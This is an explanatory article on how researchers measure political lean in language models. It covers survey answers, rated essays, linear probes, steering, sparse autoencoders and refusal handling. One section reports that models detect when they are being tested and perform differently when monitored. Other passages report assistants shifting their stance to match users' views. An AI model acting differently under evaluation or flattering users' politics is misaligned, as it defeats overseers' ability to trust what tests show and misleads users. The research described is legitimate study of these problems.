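# Internal representations of political ideology in language models versus their outputs

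## Three ways to read a model's politics

Researchers have tried to place large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a left-right scale, much as political scientists place voters, newspapers and legislators. Most have given the models survey questions or rated the slant of essays the models wrote. Newer research uses the numbers a model computes while producing its words. In some models, a simple calculation on those numbers gives a score that rises with conservative material and falls with liberal material. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) was the first paper to report such a score. A model's politics can therefore be read from its survey answers, its essays or its internal numbers, and the three readings may disagree.

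### From tokens to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave the unfinished sentence "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download. "Help" and "cost" are both plausible next words, and the slant of the finished sentence may depend on the model's choice.

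The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens, so the vector at "would" can come to reflect that the sentence is about wages. The rest comes from a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closer the match, the more probable the token.

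An activation is the list of numbers at one point in this process. Tam took activations from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Kim and colleagues took them from individual attention heads. One of their models, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Both methods require access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights private, so nearly all of this work concerns smaller open models.

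### Directions, probes and steering

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. The working hypothesis is that a model represents some concepts, including political ideology, along directions, so the point moves one way as the text becomes more conservative and the opposite way as it becomes more liberal.

Researchers find a candidate direction with a linear probe. They run many labelled texts through the model, record the activations, and fit a set of weights that predicts the label from a weighted sum. The fitted weights are the direction, and the sum is the internal score:

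*s* = *h* · *ω*

Here *h* is the activation, *ω* is the direction, and the dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding the products. With three numbers instead of 4,096, an activation of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) give 1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9. If the researcher coded conservative as positive, 0.9 is on the conservative side of zero.

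Steering uses the same direction to change the activation while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + *αω*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push and which way it goes. In the toy case, *α* = −2 turns the activation into (1, −1.8, 2.8), and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.06. That drop follows from the arithmetic and would happen with any direction, even a meaningless one. The experimenter wants to know whether the text changes too. Researchers can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it.

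A single direction may bundle many narrower things. To take it apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few reusable parts, or features:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, each *z* is that feature's strength in a given activation, and *b* is a constant. Tam trained one with 32,768 features, at most 64 of them active at once. The thirty tweets that most strongly activated one of these features all leaned Democratic, and they dealt with voting rights and democracy. A person writes such descriptions after reading the top examples, so they involve some interpretation.

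### The three signals on one question

The minimum wage shows how the signals differ in practice.

The stated answer is what the model replies when someone asks for its position directly, usually with fixed options. A researcher might ask, "Do you support or oppose raising the minimum wage to $15?" and record which option the model chooses. In American politics, "support" counts as the left-leaning reply. The researcher decides beforehand how to code each reply and whether to offer "neutral".

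Generated content is text that the model writes for some other purpose, such as an essay on wages, a summary of a news story, or the rest of Tam's unfinished sentence. Human raters or another model then judge its slant. Tam's completions illustrate the range, but they all came from a model under intervention, so they don't show how it ordinarily writes. Steered left, the model wrote about long-term benefits for workers and cited the Economic Policy Institute for higher earnings among some 41 million people. Steered right, it put the cost to an average family at about $1,200 a year and cited the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Tam lists invented attributions among the recurring effects of steering, so these studies may not exist. With the direction ablated, the model described a "boon for low-income workers" but also mentioned higher labour costs and possible job losses. A rater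 would presumably place these completions on the left, on the right and somewhere near the middle, respectively.

The internal score can be computed without a rater or a finished sentence. The researcher takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, at a chosen layer, and computes the weighted sum. The result has no natural unit, so a score for the wage prompt can be read politically only by comparing it with reference points. For example, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports that tweets by Democratic members of Congress averaged −0.086 on one such scale and tweets by Republicans averaged 0.080. The score also depends on which layer and token the researcher uses, because activations differ across layers and tokens.

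### Whose politics the score is about

Papers in this field speak of an "ideological representation" inside a model, and the phrase can cover three different things.

A probe may detect the slant of the text the model is reading. Tam's probe, for example, was trained on 190,491 congressional tweets, each labeled with the party of the member who posted it. A probe that separates these tweets shows that the model registers partisan language. It doesn't reveal the model's own views, just as telling a union leaflet from a chamber of commerce press release doesn't reveal a person's view on wages.

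A political representation inside a model may instead concern a person whom the model is describing, imitating or answering. Kim and colleagues prompted their models to produce a statement by each of 552 American politicians, then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists compute this score from recorded votes, and it runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), a study of forecasting people's political preferences, uses probes for parties and candidates including Reform UK, Germany's Die Linke and Kamala Harris.

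An internal score may also reflect the user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants from six developers on Catalan independence after users stated their own positions. One assistant's average stance ran from 1.74 for strongly unionist users to 9.81 for strongly pro-independence users, on a scale with its midpoint at 5. It gave most of these answers only after the researchers pressed it. An internal score taken during such a conversation could well follow the user's views, and a careless reader would mistake them for the model's.

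The remaining sense is the model's own stance, the position it takes when the prompt assigns no persona and gives no hint of who is asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) shows one way to isolate this in outputs. The model first responds as itself to a neutral account of an event, which provides a baseline. The experimenters then add a label for the user's identity, a first-person opinion from the user, or both, without changing the account. Any shift from the baseline comes from what they added. The baseline is the closest thing to the model's own stance, although "stance" here means a stable pattern of response and leaves open whether the model believes anything.

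Most probes learn from text slant or from represented people because party membership and voting records supply thousands of existing labels. No such record exists for a model's own stance. Researchers could use the model's stated answers as labels, but a probe trained to reproduce those answers could hardly serve as an independent check on them. So they train on tweets or lawmakers and then apply the learned direction to the model's own replies, assuming it means the same thing there.

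Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* concludes that partisan bias is a property of how models encode information about their users, but its experiments use tweets and steered prompts and never vary the user. The paper also describes the direction more cautiously, as whatever separates the two parties' tweets. An example from Kim and colleagues shows how closely a probe's score can track the passage being processed. They had a model write an essay that set out both sides of immigration, and read the probe at each token. The probe registered a liberal perspective where the essay listed the benefits of immigration and a conservative one where it listed the problems, so neither reading alone would show where the model stands.

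### Why researchers want a signal from inside

A model's outputs may not be enough to determine its politics, because there are reasons to doubt that they are stable and not misleading. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) probe eight open models because recent work suggests that a model's replies can differ from its internal state.

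The wording of a question can change a model's political answer. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped only the contested terms in a question, open-weight models changed sides in 16.9% of matched comparisons, and three closed models did so in 4.2%. The question's format also matters. A survey item on the minimum wage that offers only "agree" and "disagree" doesn't let a model answer "it depends", and Tam argues that this constraint may partly explain the left lean many earlier studies found.

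Developers also train models in ways that make them sound neutral. A base model is trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model is trained further to answer users. In Tam's work, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued the opening "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster for the American people. The tuned version described it as a proposal for universal coverage and kept an even tone. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that, across three model families, tuning raised the share of neutral replies to politicians' posts.

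| Model family | Neutral replies, base model | Neutral replies, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen | 5.1% | 16.2% |

A model that gives a neutral reply may have no lean on the matter, or it may have one that training keeps out of the text. Readers can't tell which is true from the reply alone, and this is probably the best argument for examining the model's internal representations.

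Finally, models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that examines new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The same report says that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

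OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a model which adapts to what it thinks an evaluator wants can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real-use cases, but they respected warnings less often in the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly and in 22.8% when they assumed the opposite purpose. A model might likewise answer a minimum-wage question differently if it thinks the question is part of a bias audit than if it thinks a student is asking for homework help. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments were about agents and safety warnings.

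An internal score has some of the same problems. The activations come from the same prompt as the reply, so a loaded term can affect both, and if the model processes the prompt as a possible test, the activations reflect that too. However, the score does not depend on the exact wording of the reply.

Researchers have to compare three quantities with no common unit: the model's choice among options, a rating of the text it generates, and a probe's score, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations. They can do so only by checking whether the quantities rise and fall together across many questions or many models. Suppose a model picks "support" on the minimum wage and similar left-leaning options on other issues, but writes balanced essays on all of them. A probe score that agreed with the stated answers would be on the left throughout, while one that agreed with the essays would stay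 near the middle and move only when the essays did. In a model whose answers and essays lean the same way, the score could agree with both. It could also agree with neither, either because the probe is detecting something else, such as topic or writing style, or because the activations encode a political lean that appears in no output.

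## Measuring what the model says and writes

Researchers can check an internal score against a model's outputs only if the outputs give consistent results, and often they don't. The same model can look left-wing on a questionnaire and centrist on a ballot paper. Some of this variation comes from the model, and some from the tester's decisions about answer options, wording, raters and refusals.

### Stated answers

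Most tests of a model's stated answers use questions written for people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. Polls suited the purpose because experts had already chosen the topics and the fixed options meant researchers didn't have to interpret free text. Another common test is the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements that places the respondent on two axes, economic left-right and social libertarian-authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the test's fixed choices miss much of an opinion, but uses them because generating millions of longer answers would take too much computing.

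The quiz's scoring formula is secret, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed it from the scores given to known sets of answers. On an average economic item, switching from one extreme option to the other moves a model's economic coordinate by 1.11 points. The same switch on an average social item moves its social coordinate by 0.47 points, less than half as far.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever they read. To cancel this out, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) presents each item in a forward and a reversed version, with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and scores the answers from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US). If a model agrees with both a pro-American statement (+1) and its reversal (−1), its net bias, the average of the two scores, is 0. Half the difference between the scores measures the tendency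 to agree, which here is 1. A model that agrees with the first version and disagrees with the second scores +1 on both, so its net bias is 1 and its tendency to agree is 0.

A tester can take a model's answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. Letter probabilities made sense for base models, which often failed to follow an instruction to pick an option, but they can mislead in chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example in which Llama-2-7b-chat's most probable first letter differs from the answer it then writes, and *My Answer is C* (2024) reports such mismatches on OpinionQA. A tester can also let the model write freely and then use a model to classify which option the text favours. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes this approach among its methods for simulating survey respondents.

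Models can answer differently when they write freely than when they choose from options. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested models on Political Compass statements in both formats and demanded a clear stance each time. GPT-3.5 took no side in 1.9% of multiple-choice cases and 8.7% of open-ended ones. On one statement, a Mistral model always agreed in the multiple-choice format and always disagreed in the open-ended one. Slight paraphrases also changed answers, which *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes as low test-retest reliability. A tester who uses only one wording therefore can't tell whether an answer reflects a firm position or just the phrasing.

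### A questionnaire against a ballot paper

Two forced-choice tests can also disagree. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two from Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers to 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. One question was whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the options were yes, rather yes, rather no and no.

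The second test used 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models read the official summary of each proposal and replied only yes or no. Barmettler counted how often each model's votes matched the recommendations of six parties. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German ballots, so eight models remained.

On the questionnaire, these models' answers matched left-wing parties most and right-wing parties least. The rank correlation between a party's position from left to right and its agreement with the model averaged −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell at every step to the right. On the referendums, the average was +0.34, and five of the eight models matched the centrist party Die Mitte best. A model's questionnaire position did not predict its lean on the referendums, but a sample of eight models can reveal only a strong relationship.

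Left-wing parties back change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will vote against them whatever its views. The votes therefore don't show that the models become more conservative when a decision is real. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The tests also differed in their number of options, and only the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against. Barmettler describes the contrast as one between abstract and concrete questions, but a wage floor of 4,000 francs is already fairly concrete. The results suggest only that a left lean on one forced-choice test may not carry over to another.

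### Letting the model answer "it depends"

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the match between stated and revealed preferences depends on the options offered. They studied 24 models and 16 general values, such as truthfulness and privacy, so their results apply to politics only by analogy.

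The study ranked each model's stated values by how often each value won in abstract pairwise comparisons. It ranked the model's revealed values from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

When the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas both offered only two options, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the comparisons, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

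Both changes occurred because the researchers discarded neutral answers before ranking. In the abstract comparisons, this removed the cases where a model showed little preference and left a cleaner ranking. In the dilemmas, some models chose a neutral option nearly every time, so few decisions remained to rank. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. The 0.7 therefore describes only the comparisons in which Llama gave a non-neutral answer.

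### Rating what the model writes

Testing what a model writes requires realistic writing tasks, which *IssueBench* (2025) supplies. It combines 3,916 request templates, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, with 212 political issues in three framings, for 2,490,576 prompts. With so many templates, no single one determines the result, but the issue phrases inserted into them can still share a flaw.

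*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 synthetic prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing real examples. Both sets covered six topics, three tasks (writing help, information and opinion) and three user stances (neutral or on either side). GPT 5.4 mini answered the prompts, and three other models rated each answer by majority vote on a scale from −2 to +2. When the user's stance was neutral, the average lean was 0.48 points from the middle with templated prompts and 0.07 with synthetic ones. For neutral information requests about climate change, the average was −1.63 with templated prompts and −0.39 with synthetic ones, where negative scores indicate a lean toward urgent action.

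The supposedly neutral phrase in the climate templates was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and the model seems to have treated it as a claim that the problem is severe, so the templates created part of the lean they were meant to measure. Human annotators also found the synthetic prompts about as believable as real ones, and the templated prompts less believable. Still, the smaller figure isn't necessarily right, because nobody knows the model's true lean. One-sided answers in opposite directions can also average to near zero.

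The task also matters, since GPT 5.4 mini took sides most readily when a user asked for help with one-sided writing. This may show only that it follows instructions, but it didn't follow them equally. With synthetic prompts, its texts leaned 1.82 points towards more immigration for users who favoured it, but only 0.85 points towards restrictions for users who wanted them.

Paired prompts measure this kind of asymmetry directly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They used five templates to ask models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, which gave 1,000 pairs of prompts. A judge model compares the tone and framing of the two answers in each pair to score sentiment consistency. It also rates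 how directly each answer does what the user asked to score helpfulness consistency. A model that hedges on everything does well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that argues any case it is given does the reverse.

The same researchers had models choose between pairs of US policy proposals. They placed the results on an axis built from the simulated preferences of 38 politicians and party platforms. Joe Biden is at −9.4 on this axis and Mitt Romney is at +9.5. This gives both a stated answer and a measure of generated content for the same models.

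| Model | Forced-choice position | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on policy but differ widely in how evenly they write. The consistency scores don't show which side a model favours, so a model that always favours the left could score the same as one that always favours the right. To compare these scores with a left-right internal score, a tester would also have to record which side each pair of answers favours. The prompt's wording also affects results. Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness score was 89.6% with "argue" in the prompt and 38.9% with "tell me".

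The November 2026 benchmark in *Whose Side Are You On?* compares models' multiple-choice answers with their free text about the same 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries. For each post, a model answers five multiple-choice questions about its own stance and writes both a reply to the politician and a comment to go with a repost. A judge model labels each text as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain.

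In 73% of 2,000 cases with Gemma-3-12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Even in these stable cases, the multiple-choice answer matched the written reply only 59.8% of the time, and all three methods matched 48.9% of the time. Not all of the disagreements were reversals of stance. Annotators who examined 30 disagreements, with three labels each, found 22 weakly expressed stances, ten answers that missed the post's main point, and three errors by the judge.

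### Who rates the text

Human ratings are slow, so most of these studies rely on judge models and check a small sample by hand. The judge in *Whose Side Are You On?* labelled 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed on the type of answer in 93.9% of cases. A person also scored 145 pilot answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the judges' average was within one point of the human score for 78% of them.

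Judges can also score an answer wrongly when they are not given the question. In the same audit, some assistants replied only "Yes" when a user asked whether Nazism was evil. In many such cases, one judge gave the reply a 5 and the other gave it a 0, although in context it deserved a 10.

A judge may also favour its own developer's models. Phan and colleagues had four models rate the same answers, and the model they had trained for consistency ranked first under all four. The order below it was less stable. Among the six commercial models, GPT-5.5 had the highest average when it was the judge and the fourth highest under each of the other three judges. Chalkidis used judges from three developers, none of which had made the models under test. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the judges may still share a political leaning.

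### What to do with refusals

When a model refuses to answer a question, the tester can drop the question, count the refusal as neutral or record it separately. This choice can change which of two models appears more left-wing. Suppose two models face ten questions on economic policy, each scored from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most left-wing answer and 5 is the midpoint. Model A answers all ten and averages 6. Model B refuses eight and scores 9 on each of the other two. If the tester drops refusals, B averages 9 and appears well to the left of A. If the tester counts each refusal as 5, B averages (8 × 5 + 2 × 9) / 10 = 5.8 and appears slightly more centrist than A.

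The audit of assistants contains a real reversal of this kind. It measured how far each assistant's answers on abortion moved toward the user's side with each step on a five-level scale of user views. It also counted answers that described both sides and endorsed neither as refusals.

| Assistant | Answers refused | Shift per step, refusals dropped | Shift per step, refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
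| DeepSeek | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| GPT | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Claude | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek adapts to the user almost twice as much as GPT by one method and about half as much by the other. Refusals also affected the Swiss ballots. In Romansh, Mistral refused to answer 42% of the proposals and voted yes on 82% of the rest. Its yes rate would drop to about 48% if the refusals counted as no.

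Dropping refusals and scoring them as ordinary text can both distort measurements of bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) points out that when testers drop refusals, each model is scored on a different set of questions, so the scores are no longer comparable across models. In tests of bias by nationality, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A standard filter removes refusals before scoring, which hides this gap. When the refusals were included, a word-list measure of bias treated them as clean text, and its ratio between the two groups fell from 2.16 to 1.95, making the group refused more often look better treated. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the content scores, and a political test could do the same for requests from the left and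 the right.

A model may also refuse a question after taking a side. In the audit's abortion conversations, DeepSeek refused most direct questions. Before the question, though, users had stated their own views, and DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, where 10 means legal in all cases. A tester who recorded only the answers to the direct questions would have missed that difference.

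Refusals leave gaps in the output score but not in the internal score, since a probe returns a number whether or not the model answers. To compare the two scores, a researcher must either leave out the refused prompts or assign the model an answer it never gave. This problem arises in practice with Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam probed, which produced every refusal that Kashif and colleagues recorded. Steering can cause more refusals.

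## Finding a left-right direction in the activations

The weights for an internal score are fitted to examples with political labels. Published directions use different examples, activations from different parts of the model, and different fitting methods, so two left-right scores can measure different things.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a set of labelled texts or prompts. The label can be a number, such as a lawmaker's voting score, or one of two classes, such as Democrat and Republican. The researcher then records the model's activations for each item at one token, usually the last, in one or more layers, and uses the activations and labels to fit a direction. Finally, the researcher uses the direction to score items left out of the fitting and compares the scores with those items' labels.

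Testing the probe on items it wasn't fitted to matters because activations contain so many numbers. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Most researchers therefore use cross-validation. They divide the items into parts, fit the probe on all parts but one, score the remaining part, and repeat until every item has a held-out score.

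Suppose, for the sake of a small example, that activations have only two numbers and that the fitted direction is (0.8, −0.6), with right as positive. A held-out text with an activation of (1.0, 0.5) gets this score:

0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.6) × 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

The text falls on the right, while a second text with activation (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.16 − 0.54 = −0.38 and falls on the left. The direction (0.8, −0.6) has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Researchers often rescale directions to length 1, which multiplies every score by the same factor and keeps their order the same.

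With numerical labels, a rank correlation measures how well the scores reproduce the order of the labels. With two classes, researchers report accuracy or AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right-leaning item scores higher than a randomly chosen left-leaning one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy, it doesn't change with where the researcher puts the cut-off between left and right.

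### Four ways to fit a direction

Ridge regression suits numerical labels. It finds the direction *ω* that minimises

Σ (*yᵢ* − *ω* · *hᵢ*)² + *λ*‖*ω*‖²

where *yᵢ* is the label of item *i* and *hᵢ* is its activation. The first part adds up the squared errors. If the text that scored 0.5 had a label of 0.7, it would contribute 0.2² = 0.04. The second part penalises large weights, and *λ* sets how heavily. Without it, the fit can set large positive and negative weights against each other to match quirks of the training items. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, notes that this is a real danger with attention heads, whose activations have about 128 numbers each, when the labelled set contains only a few hundred politicians.

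Logistic regression suits two classes. It converts the score into a probability that the item leans right:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ω* · *h* + *b*)))

The constant *b* moves the cut-off. With *b* = 0, a score of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.62. If *y* is 1 for right-leaning items and 0 for left-leaning ones, the method chooses *ω* and *b* to minimise

−Σ [*yᵢ* log *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *pᵢ*)]

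which makes the true labels as probable as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights here too. Some also standardise the activations first, as *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) does, so that each number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training items. To apply such a direction to raw activations, one has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its number.

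The difference of class means takes no optimisation at all:

*ω* = (average *h* of right-leaning items) − (average *h* of left-leaning items)

If a concept has no natural opposite, researchers can instead subtract the average activation over the whole dataset. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this as a common shortcut.

The fourth method needs matched pairs, such as a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about the same news story. For each pair, the researcher subtracts one activation from the other to get a difference *dᵢ*. The first principal component of these differences is the vector *u* of length 1 that maximises

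Σ (*u* · *dᵢ*)²

or, put differently, the line along which the differences are most spread out. Standard software subtracts the average difference before it does this. If every difference runs from left to right, that removes the very shift the researcher is looking for, so the order of subtraction has to vary from pair to pair. The component also has no natural sign, and the researcher must decide afterwards which end is the left.

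These methods can give quite different directions for the same data. Take four invented tweets, two from each party and two on each topic:

| Tweet | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, health care | (3.5, 4) | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Republican, guns | (−2.5, −4) | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| Democratic, health care | (2.5, 4) | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Democratic, guns | (−3.5, −4) | −3.5 | −0.4 |

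The Republican average is (0.5, 0) and the Democratic average is (−0.5, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0). Scores along that direction mostly reflect the topic. The Republican tweet scores higher in only three of the four cross-party pairs, an AUC of 0.75. The direction (0.8, −0.6) uses the second number to cancel out the topic, and it separates the parties perfectly. Logistic regression can find such a direction because it fits all the individual activations, while the difference of means uses only the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast.

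### Voting records of named lawmakers

Kim and colleagues used 552 politicians as their labelled items. These were the president and everyone who sat in the House or Senate during the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including non-voting delegates and mid-term replacements. That Congress ended before the September 2022 cutoff of Llama 2's pretraining data. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and supplied the opening of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that". The activations come from the end of this opening, before the model has written any of the statement, so they can reflect only the prompt and what the model associates with the name.

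The researchers fitted a separate ridge probe to every attention head, using DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. They split the politicians at random into two halves, fitted each probe on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two rank correlations. They tried seven values of the ridge penalty *λ* and used 1, though the choice made little difference. The best Llama head reached a correlation of 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 at *λ* = 1 and 0.843 at *λ* = 1,000.

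| Model | Best single head | Layer of that head | Average of the 32 best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.870 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.864 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 24 | 0.885 |

The researchers averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads to get the figures in the last column. Averaging more heads eventually brings in weak ones, and with 512 heads the Llama figure falls to 0.848. Each single-head figure is the highest of many, so it is probably slightly too high.

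Party accounts for most of the rank correlation of 0.85, because American lawmakers fall into two well-separated groups. In a legislature with two equally large parties whose voting scores never overlap, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would reach 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would take a rank correlation of about 0.4 within each party, so the probes also seem to pick up some of the difference between a moderate and a hard-line Republican.

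The label has a similar weakness. It is the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE, which places lawmakers who often vote together close to each other. This dimension accounts for 83% of the variation in congressional voting, according to a talk by Kim and colleagues, but lawmakers' views may still differ along more than one. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites political science research showing that when parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split even if legislators differ on several separate issues.

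Zhang adds that critics fault DW-NOMINATE for relying on the votes of a political elite, which may miss populism and the general public's more mixed beliefs. Zhang still prefers it because online debate tends to follow the same divisions as Congress, and models learn from online text. DW-NOMINATE also gives every member of Congress a graded score, and it was developed without language models in mind. A direction fitted to these scores means something like "how a person with this name votes", to the extent that the model associates the name with a voting record.

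The method thus depends on how much the model knows about the politicians named. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with three models and got best-head correlations of 0.854 for Llama 2, 0.881 for Llama 3.1 and 0.833 for Qwen 2.5. Nourji then fitted new probes to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores that other researchers had computed from their votes with a method similar to DW-NOMINATE. The correlations dropped to 0.415, 0.667 and 0.458, respectively. Nourji suggests that one likely explanation is that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English training text. The age of the data can't be the main reason, since probes for three American Congresses from the same years reached correlations of 0.798 to 0.874.

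### Tweets by party

Tam objects to vote-based labels for a different reason. A voting score places a legislator on an axis but carries no information about how partisans use language, which is what a language model produces. Tam therefore used the 190,491 party-labelled congressional tweets from September 2016 to February 2023. For each tweet, Tam recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token, then fitted a logistic regression at every layer.

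At layer 18, which Tam later used for steering, the cross-validated AUC was 0.935. When Tam projected all the tweets onto the final direction, the AUC was 0.945, and the two parties' averages were 1.94 standard deviations apart. The two AUCs are close because the probe was trained on so many examples.

Tam also asked the model which party each tweet's author belonged to, and 64.4% of its answers were correct. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers reveal. Some of the gap comes from comparing accuracy with AUC. Many tweets, such as the "Happy Festivus" message that the Republican senator Rand Paul posts every December, have no partisan content, and these tweets lower accuracy more than AUC.

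They can't explain the whole gap, though. Suppose the parties posted equally often, some tweets gave no clue to the author's party, and the rest identified it perfectly. Accuracy would fall to 64.4% only if about 71% of tweets gave no clue, and the AUC could then be no higher than about 0.75. The probe must be using something that the model's answers don't reflect. This may be partisan information that the model fails to report, as Tam argues, or regularities that the probe learned from its labels and that the model never connects with party.

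A direction fitted to these labels represents sounding like a Republican rather than a Democratic member of Congress on Twitter, which includes favourite topics, slogans and tone as well as policy. The sparse autoencoder that Tam trained at layer 18 gives some idea of this mixture. Of the ten features with the largest weights in a party classifier, five responded to recognisable political content found almost exclusively in one party's tweets. One of these responded to attacks on the administration over the tax service, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and its thirty strongest examples were all Republican. Parties out of power attack the administration more, so a direction fitted to tweets from other years might treat such language differently. Another of the ten responded to combative rhetoric from both parties, and its top thirty examples were split 16 to 14.

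Every Republican also gets the same party label, so fitting to these labels doesn't ensure that moderate text will score between the extremes. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) provides some evidence that it would. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, left, centre and right texts on globalisation and the economy fell roughly in that order along the main direction of variation.

### Statements written to order

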